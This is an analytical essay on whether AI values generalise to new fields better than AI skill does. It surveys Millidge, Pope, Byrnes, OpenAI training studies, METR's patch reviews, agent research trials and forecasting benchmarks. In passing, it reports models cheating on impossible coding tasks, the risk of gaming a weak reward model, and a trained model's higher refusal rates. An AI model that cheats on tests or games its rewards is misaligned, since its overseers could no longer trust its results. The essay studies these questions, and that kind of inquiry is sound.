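1. People gain reliable skill from experience only where valid cues exist and feedback lets them learn those cues.
2. Long-range strategy, much social judgement and rare high-stakes decisions fail one or both of these conditions.
3. AI training provides dependable feedback mainly where a program can check the answer.
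4. Where no such check exists, training can't consistently favour the better strategy, so different systems will settle on different ones.
5. Skill from fields with good feedback doesn't carry over well enough to make up the difference.
6. Skill in the fields without checks therefore drifts as freely as values do, and the asymmetry claim fails there.

Kahneman and Klein support the first step, and they credit Hogarth and Shanteau with anticipating it. The second step draws on Tetlock's study, Shanteau's lists and Kahneman's remarks about long-term judgements. Byrnes makes the point in the third step, but he also thinks that discernment can partly replace outside checks, which counts against the fourth. Larrick and Feiler offer some support for the fifth step. They report that people's expertise in one field seldom improves their performance in another. For example, skill at escaping checkmate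 doesn't help in detecting fraud. But the psychologists were writing about people, and Kahneman and Klein discuss machines mainly as formulas that might replace human judges. The fourth and sixth steps, and the application of the fifth to AI, are inferences that studies of human experts don't test.

The argument also depends heavily on the fifth step, because the first four refute only the strong version of the asymmetry claim. The weak version already allows for fields that provide little feedback of their own.

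The first step also has a gap, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions are for intuition, which produces answers without deliberate reasoning. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge of a new design without having seen similar bridges fail. To extend the conditions to all strategic skill, a critic needs evidence that careful analysis also goes wrong without feedback. Tetlock's study provides some, but Collins points out that the experts in it were filling in a survey and probably answered many questions without much thought.

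Where feedback is weak, developers could use ratings from respected specialists, but those ratings may be unreliable. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their peers would perform on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. If reputation is this unreliable in fields without clear results, ratings from the most admired strategists may teach a model to sound like them without improving its strategy.

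AI systems differ from human experts in ways that weaken the comparison. A model in training can't excuse a failure as a near miss, and it can learn from far more cases than one person meets in a career. If a thousand copies of a system each make ten business decisions a year, together they reach the 783 needed to detect a 5-point edge in about a month. But if results take five years to appear, more copies don't shorten that wait. Extra cases don't remove bias either, and in some fields there are none to collect. A thousand copies would have no more real nuclear crises to learn from than one.

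## The case that values get more feedback than strategy does

Some writers reverse the asymmetry claim and argue that values get more feedback than strategy does. People don't need to live through a nuclear war to know that they don't want one, and their opinions are easy to collect because books, speeches and online arguments are already full of them. But nobody can collect the results of a thousand nuclear crises to learn which strategies work.

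Millidge makes the case in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), and Pope makes a similar one in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Together their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can usually say whether they would like an outcome more easily than they can bring it about.
2. Their judgements of outcomes fill the text that language models learn from, and raters can quickly add more.
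3. These judgements cover things nobody can do yet, so developers can teach a preference before a system has the skill to act on it.
4. Skill in a new field requires results from that field, which often come slowly.
5. As a system moves into new fields, its values should therefore hold up at least as well as its skill.

Byrnes illustrates the third step with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one. Pope's example is nanotechnology. Nobody knows which twenty proteins to make first to build it out of biology, but everyone knows that the finished machines shouldn't take people apart.

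### Why judging is easier than doing

Millidge starts from a passing remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback. The researchers suspected that a reward model usually performs better on unfamiliar cases than the model that writes the answers. Millidge gives several reasons to think they were right.

Reward models often need very little machinery of their own. Developers can make one by adding a single layer to an existing language model. Suppose the language model has 7 billion adjustable numbers and represents a text internally as a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. The added layer computes

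score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of 4,096 weights and *b* is one more number. Training the layer means finding 4,097 numbers, about one for every 1.7 million in the full model. If so small an addition works, the language model must already represent much of what people approve of. But the layer can only use what the model has understood. If the model misjudges where a plan would lead, the score will be wrong too.

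Millidge also compares judging with checking a proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. If fifty yes-or-no choices must satisfy a list of rules, a program can check one set of choices almost instantly, but trying every set could take 2⁵⁰ checks, about a million billion. He thinks that in ordinary life, too, people can easily tell whether a situation would be good but struggle to find a way to reach it.

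The comparison between values and strategy works better for outcomes than for plans. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers all wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether air strikes or a blockade was more likely to cause one. Settling that takes much the same foresight as devising a good plan. An AI system has to choose between plans, so good aims help only as far as it can predict where each plan leads. A rater who scores its plans is scoring its forecasts and its aims together.

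Uncertainty is another difference, according to Millidge. A system that doesn't know whether people would like something can assume that they wouldn't, and leave it alone. Skill offers no such shortcut, because a system has to explore uncertain actions to learn how to reach a particular goal. A simple version of the cautious rule is to act only if

*m* − *k* × *u* > 0

where *m* is how good the system expects the action to be, *u* is its uncertainty, *k* is how cautious it is, and zero is the value of doing nothing. With *m* = 2, *u* = 3 and *k* = 1, the system holds back. The rule works well for an assistant asked to run a risky experiment, because refusing is safe. It gave Kennedy little help, because waiting while the Soviet Union finished its missile sites was dangerous too.

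Millidge's last comparison is with young children, who know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. But a child knows its own wants, whereas an AI system has to take on someone else's. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how training would instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit and partly from planning. He also warns that a system trained hard against a weaker reward model may find answers that score well without being good.

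### Why new skills may need new data

Critics of human feedback worry that AI systems will produce plans too clever for people to judge. Pope replies that this gap "cuts both ways", because training can't improve a skill without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Games such as Go have automatic scoring, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a large store of known structures. Pope knows of no such store for superhuman strategic planning, or for designing nanotechnology without experiments.

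The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people have learned better ways of doing science, which help in every field. This is close to the weak version of the asymmetry claim. Pope accepted that AI systems will eventually learn more from the same data than people do, but insisted that they will still need data from each new field. He pointed out that the scientists who developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not then work out how to build nanotechnology.

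Pope expects the same data to help people supervise the systems. If a system designs a nanotechnology factory after studying a thousand experiments, its supervisors can read those experiments too, and software could show them which ones the system consulted. But if Byrnes is right that better reasoning lets a system learn much more from the same evidence, it could get far ahead of its supervisors without producing any new results for them to inspect.

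### What the evolution analogy leaves out

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) responds to the defenders' analogy with human evolution by tracing the leap in human ability to a peculiarity of natural selection. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. When most animals die, nearly everything their brains learned is lost.

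Culture let people keep some of it. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes:

(1.2 × 10⁹) / 10⁴ ≈ 10⁵

AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run rather than on millions of small learners that they delete, so Pope sees no comparable untapped ability. He does think progress could speed up sharply in other ways, such as if AI systems took over AI research.

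Pope also denies that contraception shows how an AI system's values would change after training. He argues that each person's brain learns from scratch in the world they are born into, so a modern person is more like a new system trained on different data than an old system in a new situation. In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for caring about it. Language models do encounter human values during training. These points weaken evolution as evidence that good values won't carry over to new situations, but they don't show that good values will.

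Pope lists eight methods of improving a model's conduct and eleven recent technical advances in AI, such as cheaper training and better ways to look up information. He expects nearly all the methods to keep working after all the advances, with ordinary engineering work. The advances are fairly modest, though, and a larger change might break more of the methods. He is more worried about systems that keep rewriting their own training data, because he thinks data shapes a model's values much more than its design does.

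### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Byrnes accepts that a system with a robust motivation to be helpful could apply it to things nobody knows how to do yet. He doubts that the motivation will stay robust while the system keeps making discoveries that change its ideas and options.

He explains why with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sweet food, and tests them in Africa, where the design works well. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and appetite-suppressing drugs. The drives are the same, but people have invented new ways to satisfy or override them. Unlike natural selection, Ev is a deliberate designer who tests her work, so Pope's objections to the evolution analogy don't refute this example.

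The case that values get more feedback is much stronger for knowing what people value than for being motivated by it. Soares already expects capable systems to answer moral questions correctly, so defenders of the asymmetry claim can grant that models learn from text what people approve of. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, rejects the idea that the main obstacle is AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

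Pope's informal test of OpenAI's models is mostly evidence of what they knew. He told each model that pressing a button would make it hate humans, and argued that pressing it was a good idea because a system that hates humans would approve. An early model agreed to press it. A later one refused but couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument, and GPT-4 spotted the fallacy. The models were getting better at reasoning about values, but they only had to write an answer.

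Researchers trained a program to find its way through mazes with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner. It could navigate the new mazes, but it did not pursue the cheese as its designers had intended, because in training the cheese and the corner had always been in the same place. Pope finds this result fairly reassuring, since the program kept doing what it had done in training. A later study found that the program did head for the cheese when the cheese was nearby. Pope thinks developers can learn by experiment how behaviour in training carries over, and so get values that are close enough to what they want. That approach depends on having chances to experiment before a mistake does serious harm.

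Byrnes considers the reply that developers can do better than Ev because they can examine a model's internal workings and try to give it an explicit aim. He thinks this might work but leans towards pessimism, because the aim would have to survive an unlimited series of discoveries without correction, and nobody has seen a case like that.

He also points out that people's preferences can be bad guides. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, though in his view the risks of that research far exceed its benefits. A system that learned its values from those governments would get plenty of feedback in favor of helping with it.

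### Two tests of whether good conduct spreads

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems makes it behave well. Its researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems chose the good action, and another on the same number of documents in which the systems chose the bad action. The researchers call this extra stage midtraining, and the third version skipped it. All three versions then received the same training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

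On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the versions ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good conduct first and the one that had read about bad conduct last. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, and the order did not hold in tests of conversation, where the two versions that had read stories mostly scored alike and both did at least as well as the version that had read none. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version that had read about bad conduct did better than the one that had read about good conduct. In tests where the models carried out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

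The experiment is evidence against the hope that models pick up good values from reading with little extra effort, at least for this kind of reading. The researchers tried only one set of stories, and say that more text, other kinds of text or an earlier start might work better. The stories also gave the model no feedback on its own choices.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), another OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave a model that feedback. They used a language model to write difficult conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, along with a rubric for each. The rubrics covered fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same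 amount of ordinary training.

The model outscored the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, and by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Two other versions helped to explain the difference. One got feedback on good conduct only in health conversations. The other saw the same conversations as the main model but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions.

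| What the 5% of training rewarded | Tests compared | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in twelve fields | 53 | 30 |
| Good conduct in health only | 19, all outside health | 14 |
| General helpfulness in the twelve fields | 10 | 0 |

The model rewarded for good conduct in all twelve fields improved significantly on seven of the ten tests in the last row. The rewards therefore mattered more than the conversations. The health-only version gives the best evidence that feedback on values can carry over from one field to another. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain but still a low score.

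The training also didn't reduce any of the main model's measured skills. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 0.234 to 0.305. The score should have fallen if good values always made a model less single-minded and therefore less capable. But the study did not train strategic judgement in one field and test it in others, so it can't show whether values carry over to new fields more than strategy does.

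Some of the gain may come from the trained model being more cautious or recognising when it is being tested. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But where both models answered, it did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share underlying traits with the training, such as honesty. They see this overlap as part of their hypothesis, because a few broad traits may govern conduct in many fields.

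The researchers then tried to undo the good conduct. When they told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. They also trained a version of the trained model to give bad medical advice, and its answers on other subjects deteriorated much less than those of another model given the same bad training. But that other model had never been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. In both experiments the pressure came from outside and was brief, either a prompt or a short period of training. Byrnes worries about pressure that a system creates for itself through discoveries made over months or years.

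## How far AI progress follows what can be checked

The critics' argument assumes that AI training gives reliable feedback mainly where a program can check the answer. If so, AI systems should do better on checkable work than on other work, even within a single job. Researchers have made that comparison in software and in AI research.

### How much a single reward can teach

Information theory limits how much a learner can get from a pass-or-fail reward. If a model passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

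*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model that succeeds half the time gets one bit per attempt, which is the maximum. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, a pass is a surprise worth 3.32 bits and a failure is worth only 0.15, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits. At one success in a hundred, it is 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt makes no difference. A model that writes a million tokens to finish a software project learns no more from a pass than a model that answers in ten.

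The philosopher Toby Ord contrasts reinforcement learning with pretraining, where every token provides a signal, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token at the start. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits later in training, because the model can then guess much of what comes next.

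| Kind of training | Tokens written before a signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, early in training | 1 | 16 bits |
| Predicting text, later in training | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Pass-or-fail reward on a long reasoning problem | about 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Pass-or-fail reward on a task that takes a person about 1.5 hours | about 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord warns that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn far less from either kind of training. Developers can also raise the limit by giving credit for partial success. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little.

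The ceilings also assume that the reward is correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and a grader misjudges each answer at random with probability *e*. Each verdict then gives 1 − *H*(*e*) bits about whether the answer is good. That is 0.28 bits if the grader is wrong 20% of the time, and 0.007 bits if it is wrong 45% of the time, as little as the adviser with the 5-point edge got from each recommendation. Random errors like these average out over many attempts, unlike the systematic mistakes that Yudkowsky expects from raters.

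Ord's best guess is that scarce information limits how broadly a model improves more than how deeply. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind, while reinforcement learning may mostly improve them on subjects developers choose, such as mathematics and code. He points out that game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, became far better than people at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. In the formula for skill, this would mean a low *t* for abilities that come from rewards, which would support the critics' claim that skill carries over poorly. But Ord's idea is a hypothesis, and language models start from a much broader base than the Atari programs did.

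Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that developers need about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on reinforcement learning thin and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fast. Even if Ord's estimate is right, models can still learn a great deal from inefficient rewards when developers can collect millions of them. More attempts don't help in the same way on a task that nobody can check.

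### What Wei and Karpathy claim

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. By "asymmetry of verification" he means that some tasks, like Millidge's proofs, are much easier to check than to do. This is different from the claimed asymmetry between capabilities and values. Some other tasks are harder to check than to do. A person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

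Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The checker can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones has all five properties, while deciding whether to blockade Cuba has none. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has worked on problems like the hexagon one.

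As evidence for his law, Wei says that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. That is good evidence that AI masters checkable tasks. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how fast AI improves on such tasks.

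Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025). He argues that progress on a task depends on how far an AI system can practise it, which means being able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. In a fuller copy of the text on MarketNews, he says that mathematics and code progress quickly while creative and strategic tasks lag. Where no check exists, he thinks skill has to come from imitation or from training on other tasks, "fingers crossed".

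Karpathy now also thinks that a model's abilities depend on what the laboratories choose to train it on. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, discusses why models that are excellent at code give foolish answers about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, when the car has to get there too. Anyone can check that answer, so a lack of checks doesn't explain the mistake. This second factor makes Karpathy's earlier claim harder to test, since a model may be bad at strategy partly because nobody has tried very hard to train it for that.

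### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software allows a close comparison because a patch can be checked by both automatic tests and human reviewers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests for each. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which patches enter a project. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

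The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure to adjust for variation in the maintainers' decisions, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

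Some gap between passing the tests and being accepted was inevitable, because METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and maintainers could still reject the rest. The maintainers' reasons are more informative. They rejected some patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's standards, but others for breaking code elsewhere or not fixing the original problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as poor style. Tests can also fail correct patches. OpenAI points out that the tests that come with a patch may be too strict, because they were written for one particular change. In METR's small check, this had happened with one problem out of 27.

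If progress follows what can be checked, the models' test scores should rise faster than their acceptance rate. METR found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When only the models that led the benchmark at release were counted, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects it reversed. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the change was mostly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. The study clearly shows that models do worse by the harder standard, but it gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

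METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

### Research that runs but doesn't convince

AI research mixes engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, with decisions about which ideas to pursue and what evidence would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on both. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked original authors to review the results as they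 would submissions to a top conference.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other tried to build a detector that warns when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

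The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small data sets, often hand-picked or artificial, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that "a huge leap".

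The agents could propose a promising idea, run an experiment and read the result, but they were bad at judging whether a failed experiment was a good reason to abandon the idea. An agent learns from a crash that its code is wrong, but these agents had no comparable signal that their data set was too small to settle the question.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The researchers reran the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, though that agent found real data in which the conditions had changed.

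### Training on a model's judgement

Each agent in the study also had AI reviewers. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Across about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would fit Millidge's view that judging is easier than doing. If so, developers could use its judgements as rewards to train models to do better research.

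Developers already do something like this with rubrics. A second model marks each item as met or not, and a program then computes

score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

where *g* is 1 for an item the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and *w* is how much the item counts. A rubric with ten items can carry up to ten bits per attempt, where a single pass or fail carries at most one. Jagadeesh and colleagues used rubrics to improve a model's conduct, so the method can teach something that no unit test covers.

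But those ten bits are only about the rubric's items. A rubric for advice in the Cuban missile crisis might give points for considering Soviet motives, allowing for accidents and offering a way to back down. A memo recommending a blockade and a memo recommending air strikes could both meet every item, so the training would improve the memos but provide no information about which recommendation was safer.

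The weights can also be wrong. Suppose a research rubric has ten items worth one point each, one of which is whether the data can settle the question. A paper whose data can't settle it but that meets the other nine items scores 9, while a paper with suitable data that misses three minor items scores 7, so training favours the worse paper. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used made a similar mistake by listing the most damaging objections among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

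The copy of the model was also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" on papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. When reviewers criticised the substance, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. If a grader rewards that kind of revision, training will produce more of it. Millidge's warning about training too hard against a weak reward model applies here.

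Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A fairer test would include both strong and weak papers and measure whether the reviewers can tell them apart.

### OpenAI's figures for its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that, also by OpenAI's measurements, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. That figure measures how much work the agents did and is weak evidence of how much the work contributed to the research.

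eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives more detail. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents spent much of their time on coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and watching experiments run, and only a small part on high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

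This division of labour resembles the one in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence. OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate, and they may have kept the planning because they enjoy it, because they want to stay in control, or because agents do it badly. The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, where someone has already decided what the question is and what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled those decisions badly.

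### Whether the harder tasks are simply longer

AI systems may instead struggle with hard-to-check tasks because these tasks also tend to take longer and depend on knowledge that isn't in the prompt. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Results on tasks of different lengths help separate the explanations.

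| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Small software patches, judged by tests | The same patches, judged by maintainers: about 24 points lower |
| Long task | Improving how small language models train: agents beat human experts | Six days of open-ended research: reviewers rejected both papers |

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so length can't explain much of the gap there. Kirgis and colleagues list several long projects in which agents beat strong human results, including one that sped up the training of a small language model. They also report that an agent with a similar setup built and released an iPhone app on its own. Agents can evidently manage long tasks when they can see how they are doing. Length did cause trouble in the research projects, where agents forgot instructions and lost track of time. But both projects ended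 with more than half of their model budget unspent, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults.

The table is suggestive at best. The two rows involve different models and different standards, and the hard-to-check standard is also the stricter one.

Missing context is a better explanation for the software results than for the research results. A model that hasn't been given a project's conventions will break them, but it might follow them if someone wrote them down. In the research work, the AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults to the agents, and the agents still didn't correct them.

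The effect of task length also fits the critics' argument, since a long task can be hard to learn because its feedback is weak. A speed-up project takes days, but the agent gets a score after every trial, so the project consists of many short tasks. A research question may yield no comparable score until an expert reads the finished paper. On Ord's figures, the information available per token falls as the wait for a result grows.

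If checking is the main obstacle, automating AI research might improve AI systems very unevenly. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most skills, and that in most cases such data don't exist. He adds, in an essay subtitled *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, that automated researchers couldn't judge success on tasks they don't yet understand. Reed warns that his claims are "bombastic", and his argument is weaker if skills need less practice than he thinks. A small piece of evidence suggesting they might is that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the experts' early ideas, although nobody had given the agents a way to practise on those questions.

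## Whether skill learned on quick tasks carries over to slow ones

The agents' sensible first hypotheses are slight evidence that skill carries over from well-checked tasks to strategy, which the weak version of the asymmetry claim depends on. Byrnes explains how that could happen. Forecasting offers a way to test part of it, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

### Progress without an outside check

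In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes divides intellectual progress into generating ideas, selecting the better ones and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data.

People can select ideas by experiment, which brings in outside evidence, or by discernment. Natural selection has only the equivalent of experiment, so it needs an enormous number of trials. Most human progress mixes the two. Byrnes notes that the evidence researchers need is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well, so discernment can produce progress without new experiments. He also thinks discernment can improve without outside checks, since people who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas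 are plausible and important.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable example, though. Mathematicians worked without proof checkers for centuries, but a competent reader could go through a proof line by line and find the mistake. A false theorem also contradicts true ones, so people who build on it tend to run into trouble. Consistency checks expose far fewer errors in strategy, where several rival theories can each be coherent.

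Byrnes raises a similar worry through an imaginary "cynical audience member", who says that the fields without good outside checks, such as economics and military strategy, are the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Armies give up old strategies only after catastrophic defeats, and markets correct bad management only when companies go bankrupt.

Byrnes answers that the cynic has a point but greatly overstates it. He compares scientists who made unequal use of the same measurements, but this doesn't settle the matter, because it can't show how much discernment achieves without any measurements.

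A footnote in the same essay explains part of the cynic's pattern. Discerning researchers work out what is happening from hints, then collect evidence so direct that their colleagues have to accept it. In philosophy they can't collect such evidence, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise through the profession and hire others like themselves. On this account, weak feedback damages the accumulation of knowledge more than it damages selection, and a strategist may reason well and still fail to change what the field believes. Copies of one AI system wouldn't have to persuade one another, but developers choosing between two versions of it would have the same trouble telling which was the better strategist.

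In early 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models could often judge whether an idea was plausible but couldn't build on their judgements for long. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, whereas a model's correction lasted only as long as the conversation unless developers trained it into the model. He warned that this assessment might soon be out of date.

### What forecasting tournaments taught people

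Larrick and Feiler report that people's skill seldom carries over between distant fields. It might still carry over between questions within a field, which is easy to measure in forecasting. After Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock and Dan Gardner later described a small group of skilled forecasters, whom Tetlock called "superforecasters".

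Some of the gains came from how the organisers combined forecasts. In its summary of a talk Tetlock gave in 2015, the Long Now Foundation reports that diverse teams helped, and so did giving extra weight to the best individuals. The organisers also "extremized" the group's forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. If everyone says 66%, and each person knows something the others don't, the combined evidence probably supports a higher figure. A common formula is

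adjusted forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the group's forecast and *a* sets how far to move it. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 0.66 becomes 0.4356 / (0.4356 + 0.1156) ≈ 0.79. Only past results can show which value of *a* works and which forecasters deserve extra weight, so these methods need a supply of questions with known answers.

Forecasting skill did extend to longer horizons. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large gain, but 300 days is too short to contradict Kahneman and Klein, who called long-term political forecasting impossible.

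### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. The score is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

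ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, converts the average Brier score *B* into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the benchmark. Harford gives its scores as of mid-September 2026, and the formula converts them back into Brier scores.

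| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language model without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The gap between language models and superforecasters closed quickly, according to three Forecasting Research Institute publications. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. In the later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the difference was 0.017, and a simple extrapolation put parity in November 2026. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning the data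 couldn't rule out equal accuracy but didn't prove it.

### How solid the AI results are

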